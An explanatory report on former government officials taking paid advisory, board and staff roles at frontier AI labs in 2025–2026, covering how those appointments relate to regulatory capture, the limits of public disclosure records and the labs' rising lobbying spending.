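# Paid advisory roles for former officials and politicians at AI companies, and their effect on oversight

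## What these roles are and why they matter for AI oversight

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates or buys from. In the AI industry, former ministers, senators, military leaders and White House staff have taken paid posts at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic, and former US Army secretary Dan Driscoll has joined OpenAI. Most such appointments are lawful and public. They matter for oversight because governments make and enforce rules for the labs, test their models, restrict the models' export and set the terms on which the state buys them.

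People also move from labs into government. According to the OECD's *Post-Public Employment*, movement between the sectors has kept labour markets lively and helped people build skills. It has also raised the risk that former officials will misuse commercially sensitive information or use their privileged access to lobby the institutions they used to work for.

### Five positions that are easy to confuse

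Press reports use "adviser" loosely, for roles that differ greatly in law. In the strict sense, a person in an advisory role counsels a company without running any part of it. Their title may be senior adviser, counselor, consultant or council member.

| Position | What the person does | Duties that normally attach | What the public normally learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside adviser | Counsels the company under a contract | Confidentiality and other contract terms, plus any limits that follow from the former office | Whatever the company or the adviser announces; pay and hours usually stay private |
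| Employee | Works under the company's direction | Loyalty and confidentiality toward the employer | Little, except about top executives of listed companies |
| Board director | Votes on strategy and on who runs the company | Legal duties of care and loyalty to the company | The name and, at listed companies, pay and shareholdings |
| Registered lobbyist | Contacts officials for an employer or client | Registration and accurate reporting, on top of duties to the client | In US federal filings, the client, the issues and the sums |
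| Government adviser with industry interests | Counsels the state while holding a stake or job in industry, or soon after leaving one | Conflict-of-interest law, and standing aside where a matter touches the adviser's own holdings | It varies; many part-time US advisers file their financial reports confidentially |

In the United States, a former cabinet member who becomes an adviser can leave less of a public record than a junior lobbyist does. The difference is the lobbying contact, which the relevant law defines as a communication with an official that aims to influence a government decision. An adviser can tell a company which official handles an issue, which argument that official will find persuasive and when to make it, all without contacting any official. Cooling-off periods, which bar former officials from certain work for a fixed time after they leave office, often don't cover this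 behind-the-scenes help because they usually target lobbying.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. For example, some employees are also registered lobbyists. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that large AI developers hired lobbyists who, as congressional staff, had helped craft key AI policies. Directors and advisers differ more than their titles suggest. Directors are entitled to vote on board decisions and a court can hold them to their duties, whereas a company may ignore an adviser entirely.

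Government advisers, by contrast, counsel the state. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was one of the main architects of the Trump administration's AI agenda before he moved in 2026 to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* recounts. Many outside members of such bodies serve as special government employees, US officials who work no more than 130 days a year and may keep outside work under looser ethics rules. The concern with these advisers is what they still own. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, coded 100 news articles and found ten high-profile revolving-door cases, six American, three British and one French. In four of the ten, a public official held a stake in a company while in office.

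### What the company buys and what the official gains

A company that appoints a former official may be buying knowledge of procedure, contacts, judgement or reputation, usually in a mixture that outsiders cannot separate. The most innocent of these is knowledge of procedure, such as how a department reaches a decision, who has to sign and which objections the lawyers will raise. It may even help oversight, if it leads a lab to hand over the right documents on time. Judgement is similar, since an experienced minister can tell a young company that a plan will look terrible, and the company may then drop it.

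Hiring former officials and politicians for their contacts and reputation is harder to defend. Wei and colleagues list fifteen mechanisms by which industry can influence policy, including the revolving door, "relationship networks" and "status". The last two matter because officials are more likely to adopt positions that come from people they know or look up to. A famous adviser can therefore influence officials without contacting them, and also reassures foreign governments and corporate customers.

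The obvious gain for the official is money. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025), a study of Japan, treats the later job as deferred compensation for modest pay in office. On this account the ministries gain too, because the prospect of a good second career helps them recruit and keep staff. If the hope of such a job changes how an official behaves, it does so before the appointment, when there is no tie on record for researchers to study. Former officials may also have motives other than pay, such as staying close to a subject they care about, so an appointment is not necessarily a reward.

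### The public powers that frontier labs face

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit with roughly 30 staff. It examines models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary review of frontier models before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

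By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but nearly all the events of 2025 and 2026 took place under the old name. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The UK institute also has about three times as many staff. Britain set it up in 2023 without a statute obliging developers to submit their models, so it too depends on their agreement.

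The European Union has gone furthest toward binding rules. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can also order providers to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

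Washington's strongest powers over AI companies come from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Export controls normally govern what may leave the country, but in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied them to Anthropic, which had to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for a time. Axios described the effect as a licensing regime that could eventually reach other labs. The government can also use procurement. Earlier in the year, Anthropic would not drop its ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that a federal court later ruled against that designation.

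The government is also a customer of the AI labs. At an AI exhibition and a gala in Washington, Goldman (2025) found agencies keen to deploy the labs' models and partner with them (*Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington*). This gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they oversee.

New legislation would have a larger effect than any of this. Congress had passed no general AI law by August 2026, according to Gold, though at least two major bipartisan bills were moving through it. Political advice is therefore valuable to a lab in good part because of rules that do not exist yet.

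### Goodwill, discretion and a short list of experts

The Associated Press report contrasts AI with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. A former transport secretary paid by a carmaker might have some influence on the next standard, but could do very little about the result of a crash test.

Testing of frontier models in the United States has few such fixed points. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of voluntary tests of the models' hacking abilities. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official did not say how the government would report results or which metrics it would use. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.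 Gold found that even the companies were unsure which types of model the government meant to review. CAISI took down its May announcement within days at the White House's request. By November it had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

Any competent lawyer can tell a company how published rules apply to it, but when the rules are unpublished and still changing, the company needs someone who knows the people involved. Officials' formal roles may not show whom to approach. Axios reports that Amazon's concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who did not normally handle AI policy, listened to Bessent's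 worries about Mythos and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

Discretion does not always favour well-connected companies. It also let the Commerce Department act against Anthropic by letter, faster than a formal rule would likely have allowed. Contacts also lose value when officials leave or step back, so a company that hired someone for access to a particular official may lose that access. Sacks had stepped back from daily work by June 2026, his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and CAISI lost two directors within months.

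Expertise is also scarce. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry better informed than its regulator, and highly concentrated resources. AI meets all three. The people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have mostly learned to do so at the labs. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Paul Christiano, once CAISI's senior technical adviser, had previously worked at OpenAI. A government that refused everyone who had worked at a lab would have trouble staffing a testing body, so some personal ties are hard to avoid. Wei and colleagues argue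 more broadly that some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge they would otherwise lack.

### A tie, a favourable decision and a cause

The concern about these roles is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues use the term only when industry influence produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. A bad policy that industry did not influence does not count, and neither does successful lobbying for a good one.

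The idea of regulatory capture has shifted over time. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms want strict rules because they keep competitors out. But when Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules, and only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors. Most also thought that the industry had not captured US policy on general-purpose AI at that point, though many disliked how much influence it had. The interviews predate nearly everything described above, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether policy is captured in 2026.

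To show that a paid role weakened oversight, one has to establish that the role existed, that the government made a decision in the company's favour and against the public interest, and that the role caused the decision. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

The tie is usually the easiest part to prove, so it is the part critics count. Birhane and colleagues treat the revolving door as one of 27 mechanisms that enable capture, but they say their study does not measure how far capture occurs. Their ten cases are reports of people changing jobs or holding two at once. The number also depends on which articles were searched. Six of the ten cases came from 25 articles the researchers had gathered because they dealt with the subject, and only four came from a more systematic sample of 75 Reuters stories.

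Judging the decision requires some view of what the public interest was, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. It also requires information about the decision, and as long as CAISI publishes no results, outsiders cannot tell whether its testing has become more lenient toward any particular lab.

The hardest part of proving capture is showing that industry influence caused an agency's decision. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) criticize generations of scholars for finding that agencies decided as industry wished and calling it capture, when few could rule out other explanations. Sometimes the public interest and the industry's interest coincide.

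*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book in which that essay appeared, describes a case of this mistake. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later writers cited the decision as a favor to existing broadcasters. Moss and a co-author checked the record and found that radio engineers, set manufacturers and amateurs had all opposed the expansion, while the broadcasters were split and some of them were its strongest supporters. Ties to industry can be as misleading as outcomes when used as evidence of capture. Staff of the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 had taken bribes and lavish gifts from the industry. Many people blamed those relationships for the agency's preference for production over caution, but that preference had broad public support.

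If a lab appoints a former minister in March and the ministry drops a proposed testing requirement in June, the appointment may be the cause, but so may a change of government policy, fear of falling behind China, or a good technical argument that the lab's own engineers would have made anyway. It would help to know whether the ministry also dropped the requirement for labs without a former minister, and whether it had begun to waver before March. The American review order of June 2026 is voluntary for every lab, regardless of whom it pays, so one company's adviser is a poor explanation for it, although the industry's combined influence might be a better one. A dispute can also lead to an appointment, because a company has most reason to hire someone who knows the government when the government is already pressing it. Appointments may therefore cluster around disputes that they did nothing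 to start or settle.

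## Who AI companies appoint and what the work is

Some appointments come well before any dispute. Anthropic (2025) announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025, when it was on good terms with the Pentagon and had a $200 million agreement to build prototype systems for it. About six months later, the two fell out over autonomous weapons and surveillance, even though Anthropic by then had eleven people with long experience of Washington to advise it.

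### A council drawn from both parties

Most members of the council have a counterpart from the other party. Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri, sat on the Senate intelligence committee. Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, chaired the subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion of defense and intelligence spending. In Donald Trump's first term, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile. Jill Hruby ran it under Joe Biden. Josh Hodges advised Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, on national security, and Mike Kuiken did the same for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

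The others are Patrick Shanahan, acting defense secretary in Trump's first term; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Christopher Fonzone, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel; Dave Luber, a career civil servant who directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA); and Richard Fontaine, a former adviser to the Republican senator John McCain. Apart from Luber, five members became prominent working with Republicans and five with Democrats.

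Anthropic asked the council to help it find uses for its models in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, to help it deepen its partnerships with public bodies, and to support the development of industry standards for national security uses. The first two tasks are about winning and serving a customer. Only the work on standards is close to oversight, because governments that lack expertise may adopt standards that industry has already written. The council has no stated power over company decisions, and Anthropic did not mention how often the council would meet or whether its members would be paid.

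Several members held other positions, which Anthropic disclosed. Hodges and Kuiken were also advising Congress as members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large defense contractor. Fontaine ran the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and already belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps elect the company's directors.

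### Counselors with a brief of their own

In November 2026, two months after Dan Driscoll resigned as Army secretary, OpenAI created the post of senior counselor for national security modernization for him. He advises on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly among American allies, and works with governments, companies and universities on modernization projects. He also explains to OpenAI's teams what national security institutions need, which is close to telling engineers what a customer wants. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) connects the appointment with Daybreak, a cyber-defense program that OpenAI has opened to Ukraine and pitched to American utilities.

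Driscoll's former department is a customer too. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reports that Driscoll pushed in office to replace custom-built military software with commercial products. That policy helps every software company that sells to the government, and nothing in these accounts suggests he pursued it with OpenAI in mind.

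Driscoll may not give OpenAI access to the Pentagon, because he left after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, partly over promotions and the scale of modernization. His other connections may be more useful. He went to law school with Vice President JD Vance. As Army secretary, he also travelled around Europe to broker talks on ending the war in Ukraine, which is useful experience for a job focused on allies.

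James Baker's job at Anthropic looks more like research. From 2015 to 2025 he led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit that studied how technology and other long-run trends would change war. The Trump administration closed the office in March 2025 and reopened a smaller version that October. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon's think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Baker became the company's "strategist-in-residence" in May 2026 to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. He said he joined to work on whether present institutions can survive the changes AI brings.

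When Anthropic hired Baker, federal agencies were halfway through a six-month withdrawal from its products that Trump had ordered, so the company had little to gain in federal sales at the time. It may have hoped for goodwill later, but his stated duties and career suggest that it hired him for his analysis. Baker is also a senior fellow at a leading foreign policy think tank, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker* profile mentions both posts. Readers of an article he signs only as a fellow might not know about his work for Anthropic.

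### Former officials on the boards

Paul Nakasone, an Army general who ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command until he retired in February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June (Silicon UK, *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*). OpenAI put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across the company (OpenAI, 2024). The company explained that it had to protect its training computers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

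Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military policy, instead described the committee as an apparent attempt to regain a reputation for safety after senior staff had left with worries about OpenAI's priorities. It also objected to the use of safety concerns to push through the appointment of a former NSA chief. Both accounts can be right, since a company may need both better security and a better reputation for safety.

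Chris Liddell's appointment to Anthropic's board in February 2026 is harder to classify. He was deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, but Anthropic (2026) also cited his years as chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, praised his record at "the intersection of technology, public service, and governance".

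The press interpreted Liddell's appointment to Anthropic's board in two ways. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) linked it to the company's public dispute with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had accused an Anthropic co-founder of fearmongering. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) described him as a finance executive who had helped take General Motors public. Anthropic filed for its own share sale eight months later, so the business explanation is at least as good as the political one.

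Other former officials are appointed to check the company itself. In July 2026 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2014, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no shares in the company. Holding no shares removes one financial motive for going easy on the company, but the Trust is still not a public body.

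Paul Christiano's move bears more directly on oversight. He worked at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and then became a senior technical adviser at CAISI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit side. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on the company's board, but the Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer there. He also joined the Foundation's safety committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, so someone who knows that testing from the government's side now helps supervise safety at a company being tested. OpenAI's internal checks may well improve as a result.

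### Executives who deal with governments

George Osborne, who ran the British Treasury from 2010 to 2016, took an operating job in December 2025 as head of "OpenAI for Countries", which works with governments on building data centres and other AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, explained the appointment by saying that governments need help to understand how AI fits into their economic strategy and public services. That reason is commercial as well as public-spirited. A former finance minister knows how a cabinet weighs a large investment, and other ministers will usually take his calls.

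Anthropic filled a similar post in August 2026, when it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the appointment came amid the company's fights over export controls and the Pentagon's blacklist.

Older technology companies have filled such jobs with former officials for years. Meta hired Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, in 2018 to run its global affairs, and in January 2026 it made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president and vice chairman. Google chose Karan Bhatia, a former deputy US trade representative, in 2018 to lead its policy work worldwide. Microsoft appointed Lisa Monaco, Biden's deputy attorney general, as president of global affairs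 in 2025. Microsoft and Anthropic both pay Rishi Sunak as an adviser.

xAI's most important tie to the government was its owner, Elon Musk. He served in the Trump administration as a special government employee in the first months of 2025 while he controlled the company, so he didn't need to hire anyone to gain access to the White House.

### Staff from the offices that made AI policy

The best-known appointees mostly deal with customers, security or company strategy, while people unknown to the public more often work on regulation.

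Dean Ball is the clearest case of a former official joining an AI company. As a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. He left shortly afterwards for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relations between labs, governments and society (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

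Ball's description of his work, reproduced on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), includes both governance inside the lab and proposals for legislation. He kept his fellowship at the think tank. He told Axios that the frontier lab was a new kind of institution and that he wanted to help shape it (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, praised the thought Ball had given to risk and governance.

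Two other White House officials followed in the autumn. Thomas Lind had handled AI policy for the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, and now works on cybersecurity and strategic risk in OpenAI's national security policy team. Sihao Huang had led the AI team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he coordinated work on national security, science policy and semiconductors. In September 2026 he became head of frontier compute strategy at Anthropic. His new role covers the supply of advanced chips and data centres, which federal decisions on semiconductors and energy strongly affect. A Chinese wire report, Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), describes both moves.

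Officials from the Biden administration made similar moves earlier. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed CAISI in 2025. Under her, the institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, where she has led work on socially beneficial uses of its models, a job largely separate from testing and regulation.

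The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists others whose new jobs are closer to their government work. Joel Meyer set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz went to OpenAI after working in the Commerce Department office that funded chip factories. Meta's hires on the list came from the State Department and the White House, and several now work on its public policy. The Revolving Door Project is a progressive watchdog that wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts. Its commentary is therefore partisan, but the job changes it lists are easy to check.

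### Time out of office, and pay

| Person | Public post | Company role | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Driscoll | Army secretary | Senior counselor, OpenAI | Two months |
| Thomas Lind | AI policy lead for the National Cyber Director | National security policy team, OpenAI | Under four months |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA, head of Cyber Command | Board director, OpenAI | Four months |
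| Jon Tester | US senator | Council member, Anthropic | Under eight months |
| Dean Ball | White House AI policy adviser | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | Just under a year |
| James Baker | Director of the Office of Net Assessment | Strategist-in-residence, Anthropic | Over a year after his office closed |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Board director, Anthropic | Five years |
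| George Osborne | Chancellor of the Exchequer | Head of OpenAI for Countries | Nine years |

A former official's knowledge of current government plans goes out of date faster than their judgement, reputation and contacts. Two months after leaving, a former Army secretary still knows which programmes have money, which officers favour them and what the department plans to buy next year. Nine years after leaving the Treasury, Osborne knows few current officials' plans, but he still has his judgement, his reputation and his acquaintance with other politicians. Appointments made soon after someone leaves office therefore deserve more attention than those of famous people, and the law restricts what some recent leavers may do during that period.

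The public knows much less about pay. Anthropic's announcements about its council and Liddell contain no figures, and neither does OpenAI's about Nakasone. No figure appears to be public for Driscoll, Baker or Osborne. The policy staff are ordinary employees whose salaries are private. Liddell is the most likely exception, because US securities rules require details of directors' pay in documents such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the company's share sale.

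At a company about to sell shares to the public, salary may also be the smaller part of a person's pay. Technology companies commonly give employees shares, and someone who joins a few months before the sale can gain a great deal if the price rises. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what the former officials on its policy staff hold. The size of these stakes matters for oversight because someone who advises on regulation while holding shares has a personal interest in how the rules affect the company's value.

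### What public bodies lose

Small offices such as CAISI have fewer people to spare than the Pentagon, which can replace a retired general. The White House was already losing its AI advisers when Axios reported in June 2026 that Lind planned to leave too. According to Axios, his departure would further reduce the administration's technical expertise while the National Cyber Director and the Treasury were arguing over how to respond to the latest models.

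Such an office loses a person who can tell whether a lab's technical claims are sound. It also loses knowledge of how its policies were written. An official who drafted a policy knows why a sentence was left vague, which objection nearly stopped the policy, and what the drafters would have conceded. After he moves, the company can ask him about these things, while his successors in government have to work them out from the files. This can help the company even if he reveals no confidential documents.

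Yet the labs did not cause most of these departures. Ball left the White House for a think tank almost a year before he joined OpenAI. The Pentagon shut Baker's office. Driscoll left after clashing with Hegseth, and Biden's political appointees lost their jobs because of an election. Even the Revolving Door Project, in introducing its tracker, accepts that some non-political officials who had planned to stay may have been pushed out. Barring all of these people from working at the labs would not have kept them in government.

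Lind and Huang are harder to judge, because they moved from active policy offices and no public account explains why they left. Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told the wire service that many people saw the coming share sales as a chance to take part in something historic. She said officials who want to shape how the world governs AI can often have more influence inside a lab. If she is right, higher government salaries would solve only part of the problem, because the importance of the work also attracts people to the labs.

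The labs' appeal also makes it harder for government to rehire former officials. Many return when their party wins again, but those at AI labs would have to give up their pay, and probably their shares, to do so. Some researchers will still leave labs for government, as Collin Burns was ready to do before the Commerce Department reversed its decision to make him director of CAISI.

### Security, sales and insurance

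The companies say they make these appointments for expertise, which is a convincing reason when the expertise is in security. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that labs have recruited from American intelligence because foreign spies want their technology. The head of Strider, a firm that tracks such espionage, told her source that states target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. A lab that cannot protect its model weights endangers more people than its shareholders, so government has reason to welcome people like Nakasone in the industry.

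Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, sees a commercial motive in Driscoll's appointment. He told Rogelberg that it continued a trend at OpenAI of hiring significant officials to strengthen its relations and its business with government agencies. OpenAI's description of the job is consistent with this. Companies that sell to armies have long employed former officers to explain how armies work, and the practice raises questions about fair purchasing more than about safety testing. It raises both when the same government is customer and overseer, as it is here.

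Fear of the government is another motive. Nie Duncan pointed out that the Trump administration can hurt a lab through purchasing, supply-chain designations and export controls, and has shown that it will. She thinks the other companies learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's experience. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in September 2026, not long before Lind's move became public. Nie Duncan has an indirect connection to Anthropic, because Fontaine was running her think tank when he joined the company's council, but her remarks hardly flatter the labs.

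Critics also argue that the companies are protecting themselves against a change of government. The Revolving Door Project describes AI firms as "hedging their bets" by hiring Democrats who may hold power again while they court the current administration. Much of the record fits this view. Anthropic's council is evenly split, and the company employs lobbying firms from both parties. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reports that the company wants every serious candidate "in both parties" to understand AI and the case for governing it well. OpenAI also has reason to seek allies in both parties. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reports that the company is expanding its policy team as bipartisan efforts to regulate AI intensify across the country.

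But a balanced list is weak evidence that a company is hedging politically, because companies can hire only the people who are available. Thousands of Democratic appointees needed work in early 2025, and by 2026 Trump's officials had begun to leave. Labs hired roughly as they would have if they cared only about expertise, with many Democrats in the first year and more Republicans in the second. Evenly matched pairs on a council, such as two former heads of the same nuclear agency, are better evidence of political intent because they are unlikely to be accidental. Anthropic could still reply that it would get worse advice from one party alone.

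Hiring from the party out of power can also hurt a company in the short run. Anthropic annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI when it hired several former Biden staff in early 2025, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. By June, after months of searching, the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. Microsoft faced similar trouble more publicly that September, when Trump demanded that it fire Monaco.

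## How appointments become public and what stays hidden

Neither the United States nor Britain keeps a full list of the former officials who work for AI companies. Researchers and reporters have to assemble one from company announcements and from records kept for other purposes, such as informing investors or tracking lobbying. Someone judging whether an appointment could affect oversight would want to know that the role exists, what it pays, what the person does and which officials they contact, but no single record covers all of this.

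| Record | That the role exists | Pay | Duties | Officials contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | Yes, if the company makes one | Rarely | In general terms | No |
| US financial disclosure report | Jobs held before entering office or arranged before leaving it | Recent earnings, on entering office | Job title | No |
| US lobbying filing | Registered lobbyists only | Only the company's total spending | Issues lobbied on | Agencies and chambers of Congress, without names |
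| Stock-market filing | Directors and executive officers | Directors and top executives | Title and career | No |
| UK ministerial meeting return | Rarely, as it usually names only the organisation | No | Subject of the meeting, in a few words | The minister |
| UK lobbying register | Lobbyists for hire and their clients | No | No | No |
| Freedom of information request | If officials' papers mention it | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if messages survive and no exemption applies |

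Britain also publishes letters of advice on former ministers' new jobs, and Rishi Sunak, as a member of Parliament, had to declare his outside pay. A former American cabinet member who advises a lab has no equivalent duty.

### What companies choose to announce

A private company generally has no duty to announce its advisers, so it can choose which ones to publicise. OpenAI had good reason to announce Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, but a company gains much less from announcing a little-known policy hire.

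An announcement also describes a role only as it stood on the day of publication. Anthropic named its eleven council members in August 2025 and has no duty to update the announcement when one of them leaves or takes on different work. It said they would help the company "support the U.S. government and closely allied democracies", which covers almost anything. One member could work on data security at federal agencies and another on how to respond to a Senate bill, and readers of the announcement couldn't tell who was doing which.

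### Financial reports by US officials

Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, senior US officials file a public financial report when they enter office, every year while they serve, and within 30 days of leaving. The report lists assets in broad ranges of value, positions outside government and any arrangement for a future job. The duty ends with the last report, so a job that an official arranged in the final weeks of service should appear, but one first discussed a month later will not. Dan Driscoll, for example, would have had to list his OpenAI post in his final report as Army secretary only if he and the company had agreed on it before he left, and there is no public evidence that they had.

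These reports reveal more about people who move from AI labs into government. Anyone who takes a senior government post after working for a lab, including a returning former official, has to list the employer, recent earnings and any shares. If a member of Anthropic's council took a senior job in the next administration, the entry report would have to include any recent fees from the company. The public may therefore learn an adviser's pay only after the advice has stopped, and may never learn it if the adviser stays out of government.

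### Lobbying filings and what the labs spend

A company that employs its own lobbyists in Washington must report every quarter who they are, which issues they raised, which agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted, and how much it spent on lobbying in total. It must also list certain government posts that each lobbyist held in the 20 years before starting to lobby for the company. These job histories are the closest thing in American law to an official record of the revolving door, and anyone can use them to check whether a person lobbying a Senate committee used to work there.

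The line covers members of Congress and their staff, White House staff, political appointees, and generals and admirals. It excludes most career civil servants, so a former CAISI tester who became a lobbyist could probably leave it blank. Former officials who help only behind the scenes do not appear in the filings.

Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed Defense Department procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the central issues in its dispute with the Pentagon. The filing showed that the company had taken the dispute to Congress, but not which members it had spoken to or what it had asked them to do.

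Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased their lobbying spending quickly from a low base. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.6 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million. In the second quarter of 2026 they spent a combined $3.17 million, a record, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The larger technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites a Financial Times report. Over the same period, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter and $5.9 million in the third, when it outspent every other large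 technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

The Revolving Door Project reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million and OpenAI paid such firms $660,000. Anthropic's firms included Ballard Partners, which has links to Trump. An employer is supposed to include payments to outside firms in its own lobbying report, and those firms also file reports, so adding the two sets together counts some money twice.

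Such double counting might explain why some published figures seem to conflict. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% on the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. If the two labs spent $3.17 million of that, Nvidia must have spent about $2.9 million, yet Stan reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in that quarter. Spending is clearly rising on either count, but comparisons between companies need more care.

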